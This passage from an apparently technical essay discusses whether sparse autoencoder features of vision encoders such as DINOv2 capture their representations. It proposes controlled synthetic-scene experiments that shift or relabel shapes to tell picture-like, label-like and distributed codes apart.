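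Mencattini and colleagues show that changing the training objective can also move detail from the features to the leftovers. They trained an autoencoder with an objective that favours sharing some features between neighbouring patches, while other features represent local differences. With one common sparsity rule, its best features matched labelled regions more closely than those of an ordinary autoencoder (65.4 against 57.5, where a linear probe would score 100). However, it explained less of the variation in DINOv2's activations, and the share explained was lower by 0.11 for slow changes across the grid and by 0.37 for rapid ones. Features that are easier to name may therefore leave more fine detail in e, and a vague image from ẑ could result from the autoencoder's training objective rather than the encoder's format.

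Even a perfect image from ẑ wouldn't establish that these particular features belong to the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations exactly. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of (1, 0, 0). One dictionary can use

(0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0),

and another

(0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87).

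Both pairs add up to (1, 0, 0), but no entry in one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.25 with any entry in the other. The decoded images would be identical, so choosing between these dictionaries requires other evidence.

With those cautions, the test could narrow the possibilities. The label view would gain support if the image from ẑ were nearly as good as the one from z and the features' names predicted their activations on new images. If the image from ẑ had the right objects but the wrong textures and outlines, the features would capture only the general content, and the rest could be pictorial or distributed. If several well-trained autoencoders and decoders produced images with the wrong objects, that would suggest a distributed code.

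### A red square left of a blue circle

These results are hard to score on photographs because nobody has a full list of what a photograph contains. Synthetic scenes avoid this problem because the researcher decides what is present and where. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) has already tested objects and their arrangement separately. It used autoencoders to test whether workers, excavators and the spatial relation between them have their own features in a vision-language model, ranking the features on one set of images and evaluating them on another.

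A simple version of such a study could start with a red square to the left of a blue circle, each 80 pixels wide, on a textured background. The encoder uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The researcher makes thousands of scenes with different shapes, colours and positions, and changes one thing at a time to create pairs that are otherwise identical.

The first kind of pair changes the layout but keeps the labels the same. Moving the blue circle 32 pixels to the right, for example, leaves "red square", "blue circle" and "left of" all true. This moves the circle by exactly two patches, so each piece of it reappears intact two patches along. If the layer is a picture, the circle's tokens should also move two patches along, unchanged except for their position information, and the red square's tokens should stay the same. If the layer holds a single list of labels for the whole scene, nothing should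 change. If it holds a separate list for each patch, the same features should appear two patches along. If the layer is a distributed code, many tokens should change, including those on the red square, in ways that don't carry over to other scenes.

In the second kind, the layout stays the same and a label changes. The researcher replaces the red square with a red circle of the same width and looks at the patch in the middle. This patch is plain red in both scenes, so a strict picture would have the same token there. If the token changes, the difference is

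Δ = z(circle) − z(square).

The label view predicts that Δ points in nearly the same direction whether the object is red or green, large or small, on the left or on the right. On the distributed view, its direction should depend on all these details. The average cosine between the Δs from different scenes would measure this. (By this measure, the earlier toy code with units r + d and r − d would count as labels.)

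The researcher can then decode images from z, ẑ and e, and measure each object's position, colour and shape instead of relying on a general similarity score. Moving the circle by only 4 pixels would test how finely the features record position. A feature for "blue" might record position through its strength, which could rise as the circle covers more of a patch. The researcher could also set every active feature to its average strength and train another decoder to see how much of the image depends on which features are active and how much on their strengths.

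The same pairs could clarify what DINOv2's registers hold. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) presents images decoded from the four registers alone, although some of the examples were chosen after inspecting the outputs. When Calvo-González and Fleuret used feature inversion with Deep Image Prior on registers, objects ended up in the wrong places and orientations. A trained decoder may do better partly because it has learned where things usually are in photographs, but it couldn't use that knowledge to guess the position of a randomly placed circle.

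The study would need several controls.

- Keep some combinations, such as green triangles in the lower left, out of the decoders' training. A decoder that draws them correctly can't be recalling a scene it has memorised.
- Add a fixed amount of noise to the activations before training and testing the decoders. With ten shapes, ten colours and 256 positions, two objects take only about 29 bits to describe, so a decoder could otherwise read the whole scene from a faint trace.
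- Match the two kinds of pair for how many pixels change and by how much. A larger change in the image could produce a larger change in the activations regardless of format.
- Repeat everything with an untrained encoder and with several autoencoders trained from different random seeds.
- Compare any edit to a feature with a random edit of the same size and with edits to other features. Ferrando and colleagues used both controls when they asked language models to describe steered features, and the descriptions were much worse.

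Some results would still allow more than one interpretation. If the same named features became active wherever the circle moved on the grid, the layer would be arranged like a picture but hold labelled features at each position. That would support a hybrid, and whether to call it a picture or a set of labelled features would be a matter of definition.

A missing feature would also be ambiguous. If no feature stood for "left of", the autoencoder might have missed it, or later layers might work out the relation from the two objects' positions. Kulkarni and colleagues found matches among the features of their CLIP autoencoder for 96.3% of their 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 28% of 20,000 common English words. Many of those words don't describe anything visible, though the autoencoder also missed more than a quarter of the concepts in a list drawn up for ImageNet.

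Finally, flat shapes are unlike the photographs that most encoders learn from, and an encoder may represent a red square less efficiently than a red car. Researchers could repeat the study by moving objects within real photographs. But then they would have to fill in the background where the object had been and adjust its shadow, so the two images would differ in more than the object's position.
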